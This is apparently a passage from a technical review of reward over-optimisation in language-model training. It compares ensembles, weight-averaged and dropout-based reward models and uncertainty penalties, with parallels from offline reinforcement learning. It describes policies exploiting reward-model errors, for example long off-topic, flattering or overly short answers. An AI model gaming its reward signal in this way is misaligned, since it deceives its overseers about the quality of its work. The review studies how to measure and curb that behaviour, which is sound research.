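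Weight averaging may suppress run-specific errors more strongly than an ensemble does. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer model in which each run learns to detect feature j with probability pⱼ. An ensemble averages the runs' scores, so the feature's influence is proportional to pⱼ. Weight averaging separately averages the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it, and each contributes a factor of pⱼ, so the influence is proportional to pⱼ². A feature learned in 90% of runs is therefore nine times as influential as one learned in 10% under ensembling, and 81 times as influential under weight averaging.

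Averaging the weights of several runs could help with noisy labels, because each run memorises a somewhat different set of wrong ones. Ramé and colleagues tested this by swapping 25% of the training labels. The averaged network reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble did, and it was more accurate on summaries from other policies, though by well under one percentage point.

A feature that every run learns has pⱼ = 1, and its influence stays the same under both methods. If all the reward models favour long summaries, their average will too. Ramé and colleagues give this example and say their method doesn't remove every spurious correlation in the preference data.

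### Weight-averaged reward models under optimisation

Ramé and colleagues trained their policies to summarise Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the comparisons in place of human annotators, and much smaller PaLM reward models were trained to predict its labels. To detect over-optimisation, they scored the policies' summaries with a separate reward model that was larger and had different pretraining. They also used PaLM-L to compare summaries directly and calculate a win rate.

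In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, the averaged reward model selected better summaries than the best individual model or an ensemble of two. Averaging six models worked better than averaging two. These results held with clean labels and with 25% of the labels swapped.

During reinforcement learning, the separate reward model's score rose and then fell, as usual. Averaging more networks raised the peak and delayed the collapse. A policy trained for 3,500 steps against the average of six networks beat its starting model in 99.8% of PaLM-L's comparisons, and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%. Averaging ten networks delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, which Ramé and colleagues suspect was because the four extra networks were less accurate.

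The best KL coefficient was also lower for the averaged model than for a single one, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the summaries got worse. This is good direct evidence that reducing the error in the reward mitigates over-optimisation, even without an uncertainty estimate. The ensemble had only two members, to save computation, so the fair comparison is with the average of two networks, which beat it. This doesn't show that weight averaging beats a full-sized ensemble.

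The experiments also support the earlier warning about fixed test sets. One individual reward model was more accurate than another on summaries written by a range of policies, but the less accurate model selected better summaries in one of the best-of-n experiments. A small difference in accuracy can be a poor guide to which errors a policy will find.

Ramé and colleagues list the lack of an uncertainty estimate as a limitation compared with ensembles, which can use disagreement to limit the policy's drift. They don't test how much a policy would gain from combining an averaged reward with a penalty.

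### Whether disagreement adds anything to the mean

An ensemble can help in two ways. The mean of several scores is usually more accurate than one score, and disagreement among the scores can identify doubtful answers. Coste and colleagues separated these effects by applying their three rules (mean, lowest score and variance penalty) to the same five reward models. When the lowest score or the variance penalty does better than the mean, the improvement must come from the disagreement.

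The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the Pythia series. In the main experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. The five reward models used the same data and settings and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula.

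| Experiment | Mean of five | Lowest score, or mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, clean labels | No over-optimisation | No over-optimisation |
| Best-of-n, 25% of labels flipped | Over-optimisation | No over-optimisation |
| PPO, no KL penalty | Less effective than the pessimistic rules | Reduced over-optimisation |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.01 | Not reported as preventing it | No over-optimisation |

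With clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold reward in best-of-n by about 30% over single reward models, and with flipped labels the improvement reached about 75%. These percentages probably overstate the ensembles' advantage, because the single models' gold reward peaked before the end of the run and stopping earlier would have given them a better result.

The results with flipped labels are the best evidence that using the spread can do more than improve the average. They also fit the PPO results, in which a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid the decline, while the pessimistic rules needed only 0.01 and lost no noticeable gold reward. This suggests that using the disagreement partly replaced the KL penalty while restricting the policy less.

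The two pessimistic rules penalise disagreement differently. If the members' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five is on average about 1.16σ below the mean. With λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used in their main best-of-n results, the variance penalty averages about 0.4σ². The lowest score is therefore the harsher rule only while σ is below about 2.9 points. Both rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n, so the form of the penalty may matter less than whether the spread rises on the right answers.

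Other experiments found less benefit from using the spread. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation and the lowest score, and found that the lowest score performed worst. Ramé and colleagues cite the same work as finding that plain averaging often performs about as well as rules that use uncertainty. The two sets of experiments use different data, models and amounts of optimisation, so it's hard to say which difference explains the differing results. For best-of-n, one possible reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, which may be too small to find many answers on which the mean is badly wrong.

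MC dropout before a linear head leaves the mean score unchanged, so it can improve results only through the spread of its sampled scores. An ensemble or a weight-averaged reward model can improve results through a better mean, even if its spread is useless or missing. Dropout deeper in the network does change the mean, but there is no clear reason to expect it to improve the mean as much as training several networks would. This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of these experiments measured it.

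The design used by Coste and colleagues would be easy to adapt. One could fine-tune a single reward model with dropout, optimise a policy against its ordinary score, and repeat the run with the spread of its dropout scores subtracted from that score. Any difference in gold reward at a given KL would come from the penalty. A third run could keep the same mean score but penalise disagreement among several separately trained models, which would show how much is lost by sampling from one network.

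### Errors shared through pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models agreed too much because they all came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, an expense most researchers avoid. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task.

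The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing faithful summaries of news articles. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models of each size had almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. This usual basis for comparison therefore gave little reason to prefer one model to another of the same size.

The reward models differed much more on answers selected by best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the winner and the others to score it. The selecting model gave its own winners the highest scores. Models with the same pretraining scored them somewhat lower, and models with different pretraining scored them significantly lower still. The gap remained at every size. For the summaries of Reddit posts and the assistant's answers, two reward models with different pretraining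 selected different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

An ordinary ensemble consists of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Its members all score the winner highly because they share some of the same mistakes, so the error only shows up when models from other pretraining runs score the winner too. The gap between the two groups' scores measures part of this error.

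The formula for averaging errors shows how large the resulting underestimation can be. If all members share a fraction ρ of the error variance, their disagreement has variance 1 − ρ, however many members there are. The table compares the actual error of the mean of five models with their disagreement, u, before any selection.

| Share of error common to all members | Typical error of the mean | Typical disagreement u | Error divided by u |
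|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Optimisation then makes the ratio worse, because subtracting the disagreement steers the policy away from answers on which the members differ and towards errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies in general terms which part of the error remains when evaluators are combined and how a limited search can exploit it. It doesn't claim that correlations between errors fully describe what an optimiser will do, and a policy can find rare answers on which the usual correlations no longer hold.

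Ensembles with separate pretraining generalised better than ensembles with shared pretraining, and both did better than single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues give two examples from their assistant's answers. One answer was off-topic, and only one reward model scored it highly, so combining the scores helped. The other was long and didn't respond to the question, but every model in an insufficiently varied ensemble gave it a good score.

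Similar errors appeared in all three tasks. Policies trained for faithfulness wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and the assistant overused a standard answer format. Separate pretraining does not remove such errors if all the reward models learn the same shortcut from the same comparisons.

Dropout and SWAG are unlikely to do better on these shared errors, because their samples share the fine-tuning run as well as the pretraining, though this is also an inference. Even if dropout masks inside the backbone produced a large spread of scores on an answer where five similar reward models agree, the spread might only reflect the network's sensitivity to missing units on that answer.

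Ensembles that need less compute have the same limitation. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Zhai and colleagues' ensemble of low-rank adapters and Ramé and colleagues' weight averaging both vary only the fine-tuning. More varied adapters could reduce the errors of individual runs, but every adapter would still depend on the same frozen backbone.

Zhang and colleagues replace the ensemble with an uncertainty estimate that can be added to an already trained reward model, and they optimise the policy against the worst reward that this uncertainty allows. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such estimates capture only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and omit uncertainty about the features learned in pretraining. The objection applies equally to a Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone. These estimates still have some use, because a shortage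 of comparisons is a real source of error and dropout doesn't measure even that reliably.

### Whether disagreement rises during optimisation

Eisenstein and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that ensemble members disagree more as the policy drifts. They sampled summaries every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

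Agreement fell further between models with different pretraining than between models with the same pretraining. So the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble rises, but probably too little. Rank correlations don't measure the size of score errors, so we can't tell from these results how fast the ratio of error to u grows.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim a much closer link between disagreement and over-optimisation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO, using three values of β, and then trained it further against the mean score of three reward models that had learned from general chat comparisons. The policy's task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so they could measure true performance as the share of correct final answers.

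They measure damage by summing the positive values of the "Goodhart gap" over training. The gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, after dividing each by its initial size.

| β in DPO | Accumulated positive gap | Mean disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Both columns rise with β. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that more conservative initial training led to more reward hacking, and that the policy exploited the reward models' uncertainty. Taken at face value, the numbers suggest that a penalty based on disagreement may work poorly, because the damage grew almost fivefold while disagreement grew by 16%.

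There are good reasons to doubt the reported results. With three points, a perfect ordering in a given direction happens by chance one time in six, so the reported significance at the 5% level can't be correct. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the experiment didn't vary the initial training alone.

The gap itself is a more serious problem. It was negative for most of training, which Sahoo and colleagues interpret as the proxy overestimating performance. But under their definition, a negative gap means that the proxy had grown less than true performance, each relative to its starting value. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the formula divided by almost zero. If the policy got no problems right in the first measurement, the formula divides later accuracies by about 0.00000012, which turns 36% into 3 million. The accumulated damage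 excludes negative gaps, so such an artefact could make this run look safer than the others.

The disagreement is also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues use the standard deviation of the raw scores and don't mention removing the arbitrary constant in each reward model, so some of the 1.8 to 2.1 points may reflect offsets that don't affect how answers are ranked. They describe the correlation between disagreement and the gap over the course of training only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", without numerical values. They also never subtract the disagreement from the reward.

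The reward models disagreed more about the most conservative policy's answers than about the least conservative policy's, even though the most conservative policy's answers were slightly closer to the centre of the reward model's training data (a cosine distance of 0.163 against 0.175). This deserves a better experiment. If the result held up, distance from the training data and disagreement would sometimes conflict as warning signs, and a developer would need to know which better predicts the error.

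### Penalties from a single network

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a different single-network estimate and does subtract u while training a policy. Its reward model gives each answer a distribution of rewards, and PPO uses the uncertainty of that distribution as a penalty. With λ = 0, the policy performed about as well as one trained on an ordinary reward model. With λ = 10, the penalty reduced reward hacking and gave the best performance. With λ = 50, the policy stopped exploring and failed to learn a stable strategy.

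This is direct evidence that a penalty from one network can help, which makes it more plausible that some form of dropout penalty could too. It doesn't show which λ would work for dropout, because the two estimates have different sizes and may be high on different answers. The choice of λ also depended on seeing how each policy turned out. A developer without a trustworthy gold reward would find it harder to tell whether a λ of 10 was enough.

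*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a penalty for best-of-n based on random network distillation, a reinforcement learning method for recognising unfamiliar inputs. A fixed network with random weights maps each text to an output, and a second network learns to predict that output on familiar texts. The prediction error serves as u. The paper proves that such a penalty can improve on ordinary best-of-n in simplified linear and two-layer settings with idealised training, which it presents as an aid to intuition and not as a realistic model of language or rewards.

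The method would catch the flattering answer in the two-feature example, at least if no training answer contained flattery. Suppose the random network's output is a·z₁ + b·z₂. The second network learns a from the training answers, but its weight on flattery stays at some initial value b₀ because z₂ is zero in all of those answers. For the answer z = (1, 10), its prediction is wrong by 10 · |b − b₀|. Dropout missed this answer because the reward head's weight on flattery was zero, but the second network's error doesn't depend on that weight.

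However, a network trained this way on single answers learns only which texts are familiar, so its prediction error can be low even when the comparisons don't show which answer annotators would prefer. Suppose the training answers vary in how flattering they are, but annotators always compared two equally flattering ones. The second network then learns to predict the random network's response to flattery, and its error no longer signals uncertainty, although no annotator has ever chosen between a flattering answer and a plain one.

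## Dropout uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning and learned dynamics models

No known experiment subtracts a dropout estimate from a language reward model's score, but researchers in robotics and control have used similar methods for years. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy has to learn from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without trying new actions. It trains against a learned function that can be badly wrong outside the recorded data, and it drifts towards actions that the function overrates. Most of these tasks run in a simulator, which measures the true return, the equivalent of a gold reward. The evidence about reward models is still indirect, because the learned functions predict future rewards or a robot's next state rather than human preferences.

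### Weighting actions by their dropout variance

Many offline methods learn a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training pulls Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and γ is slightly below 1. If the data contain nothing like a′, then Q(s′, a′) may be far too high. Training copies that error into Q(s, a) and from there into the values of earlier states.

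*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) used dropout to weaken this effect. Its method, UWAC, adds three steps to BEAR, which keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

1. Score each target under 100 dropout masks and compute the variance.
2. Divide the critic's squared error by this variance, so that a target with four times the variance has a quarter of the influence.
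3. Apply the same kind of weight when the policy learns from the critic.

UWAC gives doubtful actions less weight in training but doesn't subtract a penalty from their value. Wu and colleagues also don't take gradients through the variance, so the weighting doesn't actively push the policy towards familiar actions.

UWAC beat BEAR on 25 of 27 datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores about 100. The first two rows of the table are the exceptions.

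| Task and source of the data | BEAR | UWAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 25.1 | 14.5 |
| Walker2d, mediocre policy | 59.1 | 57.5 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 53.4 | 127.4 |
| Walker2d, mediocre and expert policies | 40.1 | 99.7 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert policies | 96.3 | 134.7 |
| Robot hand twirling a pen, human demonstrations | −1.0 | 65.0 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human demonstrations | −0.3 | 10.7 |
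| Robot hand moving a ball, human demonstrations | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Some of these gains are very large. On the robot-hand tasks, BEAR's estimated values often exploded early in training while the true return fell, which looks like over-optimisation. With UWAC, the estimates stayed reasonable and the return kept improving. The highest scores are worth replicating independently, though. On Hopper with purely expert data, UWAC scored 135, whereas directly imitating the expert scored 109.

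The ablations support the use of the variance. UWAC also includes spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the critic's output can change. When Wu and colleagues kept dropout and spectral normalisation but removed the weighting, the result was worse than UWAC and worse than plain BEAR. Dropout as mere noise therefore doesn't explain the gain. Weights from two kinds of ensemble also beat BEAR, and one of them, averaged DQN, performed about as well as dropout on the robot-hand tasks. (In its original form, averaged DQN combines recent snapshots of one critic, so this may not be a comparison with separately trained networks.)

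However, the weighting could help even if the variance is no higher for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. Dropout variance grows with the size of the outputs, so if all the critic's estimates become ten times as large, the variance becomes roughly a hundred times as large and the weight on every action falls to roughly a hundredth. BEAR's constraint keeps its full weight, so the policy would stay closer to the recorded actions when the values explode. Giving every action in a batch the batch's average weight would test this explanation, but none of the four ablations does this.

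Wu and colleagues do have separate evidence that the variance is higher on unfamiliar inputs. After they removed half of the recorded positions from a simulated moon landing, dropout gave higher uncertainty on the missing side. On Walker2d, it separated recorded actions from random ones with an AUROC of 0.845. They suggest that the true figure is better, because many random actions in such a small action space resemble recorded ones. But random actions aren't selected for a high Q-value, so this test leaves out the errors that an optimiser would tend to select.

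### Penalising an uncertain dynamics model

The closest match to the pessimistic reward comes from driving. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The data came from 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of a motorway, with 5,596 car trajectories. They then froze the model and trained a driving policy on its predictions, minimising

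C + λU, summed over the predicted steps.

C is a penalty for getting too close to other cars or leaving the lane. U is the variance of the predicted next state across dropout masks, summed over its components. Unlike UWAC, this method differentiates U, so the policy learns to choose actions whose outcome the model predicts consistently.

Henaff and colleagues report that the same kind of control worked substantially better with the dropout penalty than without it. They tested the policies in a simulation where the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. The result is good evidence that a dropout penalty can restrain a policy trained against a fixed network.

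However, dropout may work better for a dynamics model than for a reward model. In the two-feature example, dropout missed flattery because the reward model's only output gave flattery zero weight. The driving model predicts an image of the surrounding traffic as well as the car's position and speed. An unfamiliar input is more likely to affect at least one of these many outputs, and variation in any of them adds to U.

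Dropout dynamics models go back at least to *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016). PILCO is a control method that learns a task from very few trials by planning with a Gaussian process, which gives well-behaved uncertainty estimates but becomes slow on large datasets. Gal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a dropout network. On the task of swinging up a pendulum attached to a moving cart, their version reached a final cost 25% lower than PILCO's but took slightly more trials to learn.

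They added no separate penalty for uncertainty. The cost is close to its maximum everywhere except near the goal, so a plan with widely scattered predictions gets a high average cost anyway. The method worked with dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.1. It failed at zero, which leaves no uncertainty in the model's weights, and at 0.2, probably because the network could no longer fit the data.

Even at a good dropout rate, the samples weren't enough by themselves. Gal and colleagues had to replace the predicted states at every step with samples from a single normal distribution. Without this change, training got stuck on a policy that sent half of the predicted swings clockwise and half anticlockwise. Their setting was also more forgiving than one with a fixed reward model, because each trial added 25 new measurements that could correct the dynamics model's errors.

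### Dropout critics in small ensembles

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) asked in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* whether dropout could replace most of an ensemble. They started from REDQ, which trains ten critics and computes each target from the lower estimate of two critics chosen at random. This rule is mildly pessimistic, because the lower of two independent, normally distributed estimates with standard deviation σ averages 0.56σ below the mean.

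DroQ uses only two critics, each with dropout and layer normalisation. On four simulated walking tasks, it earned about the same return as REDQ, with similarly small errors in its value estimates. Each update took less than half as long as in REDQ, and DroQ had about a fifth as many parameters.

The test more relevant to reward models used only one dropout critic. Hiraoka and colleagues scored each target twice with the same critic under different dropout masks and used the lower score. This produced a lower return than using two dropout critics. Hiraoka and colleagues note that Jaques and colleagues proposed the same single-critic target in 2019 for learning dialogue from human preferences.

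This fits the view that masks on one network miss some of the variation between separately trained networks. It isn't proof, because the second critic also improves the average estimate that the policy learns from. These experiments also don't use a fixed dataset. The policy keeps acting in the simulator, so it soon collects data showing that an overrated action is bad.

### Separate sweeps of pessimism and dropout

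UWAC and DroQ combine dropout with some form of caution, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Özalp (2026) varied the two separately in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*. Its critic outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its targets use μ − λσ. Here σ represents random variation in the targets, which Özalp classes as aleatoric. Dropout, at a rate of 0.01, only regularises the networks.

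In the first sweep, Özalp kept dropout on and tried five values of λ from 0 to 0.5. Raising λ lowered the value estimates, as intended, but the best setting varied greatly between tasks. Going from λ = 0 (no pessimism) to λ = 0.5 raised the return on Hopper from 1,132 to 3,364 but lowered it on the moon-landing task from 266 to −78.

The second sweep held λ fixed and put dropout in the policy network, the critic, both or neither. The pattern of overestimation was similar with and without dropout, except on Hopper, where learning didn't converge unless the critic had dropout. Dropout in the policy network consistently improved the return. Özalp concludes that dropout mainly stabilises training, while the pessimism term controls overestimation.

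Özalp's result agrees with Wu and colleagues' ablation and the earlier proof about averaged masks, which both suggest that dropout noise alone doesn't make a policy cautious. The result doesn't refute UWAC, because Özalp never used the spread across masks as an uncertainty estimate. The study is also a single-author preprint, its agent kept access to the simulator while learning, and its dropout rate of 0.01 is low.

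Özalp also argues that a policy shouldn't avoid epistemic uncertainty, because unfamiliar actions are the ones worth exploring. That makes sense when trying an action reveals its true reward, but not when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model, because writing an unfamiliar answer then reveals nothing about its true quality. The sensitivity to λ probably does apply to reward models, and it's a bigger problem there without a simulator in which to compare settings.

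### Dropout against ensembles in recent work

Recent work on model-based offline learning generally estimates the uncertainty u with an ensemble. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic penalised reward as r − λu, the same formula as the pessimistic reward, with ensemble disagreement as the typical u. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ensembles because earlier studies found them more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses them and found no appreciable benefit from more than ten networks.

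These choices are better evidence of common practice than of how badly a dropout penalty would perform. Ensembles also have a scaling problem, because the size of their disagreement depends on the task. *UNIQ* (2026) notes this and rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to set the width of an error bar.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, provide a comparison, but they used the uncertainty to control training, not as a penalty. They trained dynamics models of simulated robots by having each model predict many steps ahead from its own predictions. They stopped each sequence of predictions once the uncertainty passed a threshold, but never before the fourth step. They set the threshold early in training to the model's uncertainty two steps ahead, so sequences could grow longer only if the uncertainty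 later fell.

With an ensemble of five prediction heads on a shared backbone, the uncertainty fell and the sequences grew. On one robot, this method needed 72% fewer prediction steps than training with a fixed length of 32, with a slightly lower final error. With dropout, the sequences mostly stayed at the four-step minimum at rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and clearly lengthened only at 0.8. Zymla and colleagues prefer the ensemble because dropout adds a sensitive hyperparameter. The dropout result is also consistent with Osband's complaint that dropout's spread need not shrink as a model learns.

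In a further simulation with the ensemble-trained model, they subtracted an uncertainty penalty while training a policy. When the penalty was too small, the policy earned more in the model's predictions than in the simulator. The penalty closed this gap, depending on λ. Repeating this test with dropout would show much more directly whether dropout's uncertainty estimate u is large enough where a policy exploits the model.

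### How far the comparison with reward models holds

A critic learns from its own predictions, so its errors can accumulate. If every target adds a new overestimate of 1 to the discounted one it copies, then with γ = 0.99 the error eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Much of UWAC's benefit probably comes from slowing this accumulation. A reward model learns once from annotators' choices and never from its own scores for the policy's answers, so its errors don't accumulate this way. (PPO usually trains a critic as well, but a better critic wouldn't correct the reward model.) This makes the reward model's task easier in one respect, but it also makes UWAC's large gains a poor guide to how much dropout would help reward models. Henaff and colleagues' result suggests that dropout can help without a self-trained critic, although their model's prediction errors still build up over a simulated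 drive.

The difference in action spaces is less favourable to dropout. The driving policy chooses two numbers, acceleration and steering, and the robot hand has 24 degrees of freedom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible answers of 500 tokens. A few million recorded actions can cover much of a small space, which leaves an optimiser few places where the value is too high and u too low. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found that dropout with learned rates gave error bands that contained the correct result in all five held-out crash simulations, but limits this conclusion to smooth problems with few dimensions. A language policy has far more ways to find an error that dropout misses, even if the KL penalty keeps it near its starting model.

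Dropout is also less suited to reward models because of how their backbones were trained. UWAC, DroQ and the pendulum model used small networks that had dropout from the first training step, so every part of the network learned to work with missing units. Current language backbones probably never learned this, so dropout throughout the backbone may mainly measure the damage that dropout itself does to the predictions. Pretraining could partly compensate by making the reward more accurate on unfamiliar answers, which would leave less error for u to cover. Using dropout only in the adapters avoids most of the damage, but in the tests on Llama 2 it barely changed the model's predictions.
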